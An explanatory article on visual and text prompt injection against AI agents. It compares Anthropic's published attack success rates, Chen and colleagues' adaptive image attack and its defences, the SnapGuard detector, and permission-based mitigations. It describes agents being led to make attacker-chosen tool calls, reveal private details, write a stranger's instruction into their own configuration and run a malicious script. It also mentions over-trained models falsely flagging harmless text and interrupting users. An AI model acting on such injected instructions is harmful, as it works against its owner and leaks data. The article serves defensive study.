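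Malwarebytes therefore also recommends restricting access to secrets and watching for agents that make unusual attempts to read passwords or configuration files, neither of which depends on recognising the instruction. An agent without access to the .env file could not have leaked it, even if it had read Ghostcommit's picture and followed every word. Restricting access is somewhat inconvenient for developers, because an agent sometimes needs a real password to run or test the program it is working on, but they can often give it a separate one that opens only a test database.

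## How well models and defences hold, November 2025 to December 2026

Keeping secrets away from an agent limits the damage an injection can do, but developers also want models that ignore injected instructions and safeguards that catch them. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on both. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the attack success rates it reported for agents that use a browser or a computer ranged from 0% to over 90%. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues used only images to make two leading commercial models call a tool of the attacker's choice in 47% of cases. These figures come from different attacks on different systems, and some count attempts while others count scenarios, so they don't necessarily conflict.

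### What Anthropic's percentages count

The earliest figures are for Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's browser extension, which Anthropic attacked with a program that combines known injection techniques. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the existing safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic counts only attacks that the model encountered, because an agent may never open the part of a site containing the injection. Each rate comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the "1%" Anthropic quotes for this model must be the share of single attempts that succeed.

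Anthropic tested attacks on Opus 4.6 as it used a computer through a graphical interface, and published the results in the model's system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks. Shade, an attack program from the security company Gray Swan that learns from its earlier attempts, succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts. Within 200 attempts, it succeeded at least once in 11 of 14 scenarios (78.6%). Safeguards lowered the two rates to 9.7% and 57.1%.

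These figures depend heavily on the attacker. On the same test, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before answering, had an attack success rate of 0% against an earlier version of Shade. The rate rose to 28.0% when Gray Swan supplied a stronger version. Anthropic adds that the test favours the attacker, since the scenarios are simple and the agent can always find the injection.

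The browser figures jumped for a similar reason. Without safeguards, 0.29% of attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded across 389 scenarios, compared with 31.5% against Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. Opus 4.8 faced new attacks because its rate on the old test was close to zero. Anthropic worked with professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. They developed attacks on Opus 4.7 in more complex web environments, and Anthropic selected 129 of these for the new test. Safeguards reduced Opus 4.8's rate to 0.5% of attempts, with at least one success in 5 of the 129 scenarios.

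Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no successful attacks in the 129 scenarios when the company's strongest safeguards, which it calls auto mode, were on.

| Model and test | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | 8.0% | 1.4% | Attacks encountered |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 9.7% | Single attempts |
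| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 78.6% | 57.1% | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 0.5% | Attacks encountered |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 62.8% | 3.9% | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.7% | 0% | Single attempts |
| Opus 5, browser | 8.5% | 0% | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each |

*Opus 4.6, 4.8 and 5 used extended thinking.*

The zero comes from 1,290 attempts, ten in each of 129 scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, the true failure rate could still be about 2% of scenarios. Anthropic also seems to have reused the attacks that red-teamers had developed against Opus 4.7, because the card's rates for Opus 4.8 without safeguards exactly match those in that model's own system card. Opus 5 in auto mode withstands those attacks, but someone who studied Opus 5 itself might find others that work, as happened each time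 an earlier model's failure rate approached zero.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is therefore too optimistic, at least in its title. The zero result also depends on auto mode, since the model alone failed in 11 scenarios. According to the same article, OpenAI admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

None of the browser figures measures visual prompt injection separately, because Anthropic reports one combined rate for injections that reach the model through screenshots and through page reads, which deliver the page as text. The test on graphical interfaces comes closer, because those agents work from screenshots. In that test, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded. All the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 15 of 200 attempts worked.

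### What other companies publish

According to a VentureBeat comparison, other developers had published much less by June 2026. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 included only one injection score, for known attacks delivered through connectors, which link the model to other services. Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Meta's published test was AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks.

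In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic compares several companies' models on a benchmark from Gray Swan, government institutes in Britain and the United States, and several model developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that people devised in a competition. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

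Anthropic has an interest in such a ranking, but Claude ran without extra safeguards, while the other models ran on their public services, which may include some. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not comparable with the others, because participants in the competition had attacked that model directly. The benchmark includes computer use but gives no separate rate for images.

Benchmark scores can also change after publication. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts 63% of the time on an older Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic later gave 16.5% for the same model and number of attempts, after the benchmark's grading was corrected. The two figures may also cover different settings and sets of attacks.

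### An image against a real request

Chen and colleagues tested attacks carried by the image alone. They paired each of 100 document images with an ordinary user question and tried two attacker goals on three commercial and three open models.

For the first goal, the system prompt contained an invented person's private details and an instruction not to reveal them. The attacker succeeded if the answer included one particular detail, such as a health condition. For the second, the model was allowed to call a tool only if the user's request explicitly required it. The attacker succeeded only if the model made the call, rather than just announcing it, in the proper format and with exactly the values the attacker had chosen.

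Three earlier methods did badly under these conditions. Pictures computed on four CLIP models never succeeded, and neither did pictures computed on three open vision-language models. The third method, CoTTA, adjusts a picture so that a model's internal representation of it resembles that of a written instruction. Its highest success rate was 10%, for tool calls on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Chen and colleagues suggest that calculated pictures transfer so poorly because language models have so many possible outputs. A classifier with K classes has K possible answers, so a picture made for one classifier has a reasonable chance of producing the same wrong answer on another. A language model with a vocabulary of N tokens has Nᴸ possible outputs of length L. With a vocabulary of 129,000, there are about 10¹⁰² possible outputs the length of a 20-token tool call, and a single wrong token can make the call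 fail.

Plain written instructions in the style of VPI-Bench worked slightly better. They produced the tool call in 18% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9% on GPT-5.5 and none on Claude Opus 4.7, and they never extracted private details from a commercial model. The models can read such text, but they may treat it as part of the document rather than as a command.

In the team's own attack, Repeat-After-Me, the image specifies how the reply should begin, so the model can comply and still answer the user's question afterwards. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, revises the text in the image using the target's responses and a library of phrasings that have worked before, with up to 1,600 queries per case. The researchers chose Opus 4.6 because it was the best attacker among the models that did not refuse.

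| Target | Tool call, plain instruction | Tool call, new method, one try | Tool call, adaptive attack | Private detail, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 4% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 6% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 32% | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 78% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% | 29% | 85% | 82% |

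The adaptation accounts for nearly all of the attacks' success on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Half of the successful attacks on Opus 4.7 took at least 17 rounds of 32 images, or about 540 queries. Those queries cost money, and a provider might notice hundreds of similar images with suspicious text. The median attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro took one round.

The rates for private details are less alarming than they look, because the model puts the detail in its reply. That reply normally goes to the user, who may well be the person the detail is about. To steal the detail, an attacker would need to be able to read the reply, for instance in a shared channel. A forced tool call can do damage even if nobody reads the reply.

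An attacker may not know which model the victim uses or what the victim will ask, so Chen and colleagues also tested how well the attack transfers. Injections developed against Opus 4.7 forced the tool call in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers kept the same target model but moved an injection to a different document with a different question, the rates were 30% for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Gemini, about two thirds of the rates when the attack could be adapted to the actual question.

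A person could normally read the line added to the document. When the researchers made it blend into the page, the attack stopped working on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but still succeeded 77% of the time on Gemini. Hidden text like that in Brave's demonstration is therefore a much bigger problem for some models than for others.

### Adding an image to a text attack

Agents often receive text and images together. Chen and colleagues simulated OpenClaw, an open agent program, in a channel on the chat service Discord. The attacker, a stranger in the channel, could send the agent messages and pictures. OpenClaw's prompts include a rule against following instructions in outside data, and they mark strangers' messages as untrusted. The attacker wanted the agent to add a sentence permitting something its owner had not allowed to one of the agent's own configuration files.

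Text-only attacks never worked on GPT-5.5, even after 1,600 steps of automatic revision, and worked 32% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the attacker paired a simpler text message with an adapted image, the success rate rose to 90% on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The agent loads these configuration files into its system prompt every time it starts. A stranger's instruction therefore moves from the least trusted part of the context to the most trusted, and it stays there until someone removes it. The researchers also sent one of their images with a text message to a real OpenClaw agent, which downloaded and ran a malicious script.

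The increase from 0% to 90% shows that adding an image can defeat protections that hold against text. The researchers report no test of the image alone on OpenClaw, so its effect without the text is unknown. The agent's owner had also not given it a competing task, which made the attack easier than in the document experiment.

### One model, four measurements

Chen and colleagues attacked Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic published its own figures for that model alongside those for Opus 4.8, and the figures vary widely from one test to another.

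| Test of Opus 4.7 without safeguards | Single attempt | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat-After-Me, forced tool call | 4% | 47% within 1,600 queries |
| Anthropic, graphical interface | 0.46% | 7.1% within 200 attempts |
| Anthropic, coding | 2.3% | 60% within 200 attempts |
| Anthropic, browser | 40.0% | 78.3% within 10 attempts |

*Anthropic's tests used extended thinking.*

Anthropic's red-teamers broke more scenarios with ten attempts than Repeat-After-Me did with 1,600 queries. Both teams found this model vulnerable, so their results for it do not conflict. The near-zero figures are for a later model and a product with more safeguards, neither of which Chen and colleagues tested.

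Where the image appears in the request may also matter. Chen and colleagues put it in the user's message, whereas Anthropic defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction in a tool result. Chen and colleagues expect their attack to work less well in tool results, because these have less authority. Screenshot agents normally receive images as tool results, so the 47% is more relevant to assistants whose users upload documents they got from someone else.

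The attacks' goals also differ. Repeat-After-Me succeeds as soon as the model issues the call. In Anthropic's browser test, a program checks whether the injection has succeeded within the environment, and an agent may need several steps to reach that point. As in AgentHijack, a model can start to follow an instruction but fail to carry it out.

### Warnings, blurring and transcripts

Chen and colleagues tried seven simple defences on the images they had already made. Some add a warning to the system prompt, and some make the image less clear. Others use a separate model, GPT-5-mini, to transcribe the text in the image, and give the agent the transcript along with the image. The table shows how often the forced tool call still succeeded.

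| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning to call tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Transcript without suspected injections | 38% | 19% | 46% |
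| The same transcript, plus a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full transcript, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence worked well on all three models. The warning about tool calls hardly affected GPT-5.5, although it included an example of this kind of injection. Halving the resolution was the most effective defence on GPT-5.5 and the least effective on Opus 4.7. A developer who switches models would have to test each defence again.

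The most consistent defence left the attacker's text in the transcript and added reminders before and after it that the content was untrusted. This worked better than deleting suspected injections, perhaps because the reminders supply a label that text in a picture lacks. Microsoft uses a similar technique for text, called spotlighting, which isolates untrusted input, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

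The attacker could not adapt to any of these defences, so the results probably overstate how well the defences work. Chen and colleagues also measured only the attack's success, not the defences' effect on normal work. Blurring a document presumably makes small print harder to read, and producing a transcript requires another model call for every image. Both drawbacks would add up quickly for a screenshot agent that looks at the screen after each action.

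### What training achieves

Anthropic also trains Claude itself to resist injected instructions. During reinforcement learning, it shows Claude simulated web content containing such instructions and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to follow them, even when they look official or urgent.

The 129 browser scenarios give some idea of the effect, since Anthropic ran them on several models without safeguards:

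| Model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 78.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 62.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 55.0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 8.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 7.0% |

Opus 5 does much better than Opus 4.8 against the same attacks. Opus 4.7 is at a disadvantage in the comparison because the red-teamers developed the attacks against it. Anthropic does not say how much of the improvement comes from injection training, and the models differ in many other ways.

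More capable models do not seem to be more resistant. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 stronger than Opus 5 at exploiting software vulnerabilities, yet attackers hijacked Mythos 5 eight times as often in this test. A newer model can also be less resistant than the one it replaces. Mythos 5 had a higher rate than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, whose rate was only 5.9%.

Extended thinking does not reliably help either. It raised Opus 4.8's rate in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5% but lowered it in coding from 17.4% to 7.0%. A developer who changes this setting to get better answers may therefore also make the agent more or less likely to follow injections, and it is hard to predict which.

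Training models to resist hidden instructions also increases false alarms, in which a model treats harmless text as an attack and interrupts the user's work. Anthropic accepted slightly weaker resistance in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7 on some tests in return for fewer such interruptions. It gives no figure for the interruptions, so outsiders cannot judge whether this was a good trade.

### SnapGuard and cheap detection

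In April 2026 Du and colleagues presented SnapGuard, a detector that checks screenshots on an ordinary processor without a large model. Like Cisco's embedding distance, it relies on a warning signal that takes little compute to find, but it needs no text to compare with the image.

SnapGuard combines two checks. The first measures how unevenly a page's sharp edges are distributed. At each pixel it calculates g, the strength of the change in brightness, and then takes the variance of g over the whole screenshot:

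φ = mean(g²) − (mean g)²

If half the pixels have g = 0 and half have g = 200, the mean is 100 and the mean of the squares is 20,000, so φ is 20,000 − 100² = 10,000. If every pixel has the same g, φ is zero. Du and colleagues found that φ tends to be high for normal web pages and low for pages with malicious content. The program flags a screenshot when φ is below a fixed limit.

The second check runs OCR on the original screenshot and on a copy with the nearly white areas inverted, which can make faint text readable. The program then searches both transcripts for phrases that call for an action, such as requests for a password or invitations to follow a link.

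The researchers tested SnapGuard on 2,185 malicious images from eight kinds of attack and 948 harmless ones. On average it caught 66% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless images. They compared it with GPT-4o, which they simply asked to look for injections.

| Attack | SnapGuard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups | 70% | 84% |
| Instructions in posts by other users (WASP) | 71% | 92% |
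| VPI-Bench, browser agents | 82% | 89% |
| VPI-Bench, computer-use agents | 81% | 93% |
| Commands in hidden page elements (EIA) | 80% | 80% |
| Calculated changes to a rendered page (WebInject) | 53% | 0% |
| Altered product pictures | 75% | 4% |
| Screenshots containing altered pictures | 13% | 0% |

GPT-4o did as well as SnapGuard or better on attacks that used words, and it raised no false alarms. SnapGuard's higher average comes entirely from calculated and altered pictures, which GPT-4o almost never recognised. The two detectors complement each other, but both missed most altered pictures that were part of a larger screenshot, which is how a screenshot agent would encounter them.

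SnapGuard takes 1.81 seconds per image, nearly all of it for OCR, compared with 14.5 seconds for GPT-4o. Du and colleagues used DeepSeek-OCR to transcribe the images and ran several text filters on the transcripts. The best filter caught 29% of the attacks, and Meta's Prompt Guard caught 7%. The transcription alone took 79 seconds per screenshot on their equipment.

False alarms are the greater obstacle to using SnapGuard with an agent. Its 9% false-alarm rate is an average of 4% for pictures containing text and 14% for screenshots. If an agent takes 20 screenshots during a task and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.86²⁰, or about 95%. In practice, consecutive screenshots look alike, so false alarms would probably cluster on certain pages. Checking all 20 screenshots would also add 36 seconds to the task.

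The low values of φ may also partly reflect plain pages in the test set, since a simple login form has few edges too. An attacker who controls a page could add varied content until φ looked normal. SnapGuard held up well when Du and colleagues tested it on images with random noise, but that test does not measure how well it would resist an attacker who adapts to the detector.

### Detectors that read the model's own activity

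Anthropic uses probes, small programs that check the model's internal activity for signs of an injection while it processes a tool result. Only someone with the model's weights can build this kind of detector. The probes avoid the mismatches that can arise between a separate checker and the agent.

Anthropic's safeguards had a much greater measured effect in the browser than on graphical interfaces. They cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5% in the browser, but only from 7.1% to 5.1% on graphical interfaces. On graphical interfaces, at least one attack succeeded within 200 attempts in 50.0% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a difference of one scenario that Anthropic attributes to chance.

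The safeguards may detect injected text better than injected pictures. That could explain the difference, since browser agents can read pages as text while the others depend on screenshots. This is only a guess, because the two tests also used different attackers and scenarios. Anthropic could settle this by publishing separate browser results for screenshots and for pages read as text.

Safeguards can also be too sensitive. When Anthropic updated its safeguards for Opus 4.6, false alarms in real use fell to a fifteenth of their previous level. In the browser test, attacks succeeded in 3 of 389 scenarios with the updated safeguards and in 1 with the old ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, and a company would accept it for such a large reduction in needless interruptions.

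### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Auto mode adds a second layer, a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls by the agent. Because it checks the agent's actions, it can stop an attack even if the instruction in the image went undetected. Anthropic notes that an attack has to get past both the probes and this classifier.

The classifier's separate contribution is hard to work out. Attacks on Opus 4.8 with extended thinking succeeded in 5 of the 129 browser scenarios with the earlier safeguards and in 1 with auto mode. Without extended thinking, the number rose from 0 to 1. These counts are too small for a firm conclusion, and the card does not include the number of legitimate actions that auto mode blocks.

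Restricting permissions has a more predictable effect. In the document experiment by Chen and colleagues, the user's questions never required the tool that the attacker wanted the model to call. Offering only the tools needed for each question would have prevented every one of those calls, whatever was in the image. Likewise, if OpenClaw had been unable to write to its own configuration files, the stranger's sentence could not have become part of the system prompt.

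Useful tasks often need tools that an attacker could misuse. An agent that answers email must be able to send it, and an attacker can try to change the recipient or the contents. A permission can cover only some uses of a tool, such as replies to people who have already written to the user. That rule would block email to an unknown address, but not to an attacker who had sent the first message.

User confirmation helps in some of these cases, provided that the request shows what the user needs to judge it. A request that mentions only a file edit would not expose the OpenClaw attack, because agents edit files all the time. The user would have to see the file's name and the sentence the agent is about to add. The program has to take these details from the tool call itself, since a deceived model could describe its action misleadingly. People who receive dozens of requests will also start approving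 them without reading, so confirmation works best for a few serious actions, such as payments or changes to the agent's own rules.

A stricter approach fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Suppose a user wants the total from a supplier's invoice entered in a spreadsheet. A model can write a three-step plan from this request alone: open the invoice, extract the total, and write it in a certain cell. An ordinary program then carries out the steps, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns a single number. An instruction hidden in the invoice can make that number wrong, but it cannot add a step, such as emailing the file to a stranger.

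The approach suits screenshot agents less well, because they cannot know where to click until they have seen the screen. The plan can include pressing "Save", but a model still has to find the button in an image that an attacker may have influenced. Attacks such as MIRAGE and the 2024 pop-ups target this step by drawing the click to the wrong place. A fixed plan could still limit which programs and websites the agent opens. If a step requires the agent to respond to what it finds, for instance by closing an unexpected dialog box, the plan has to allow actions that nobody listed in advance, and an attacker can try to exploit that.
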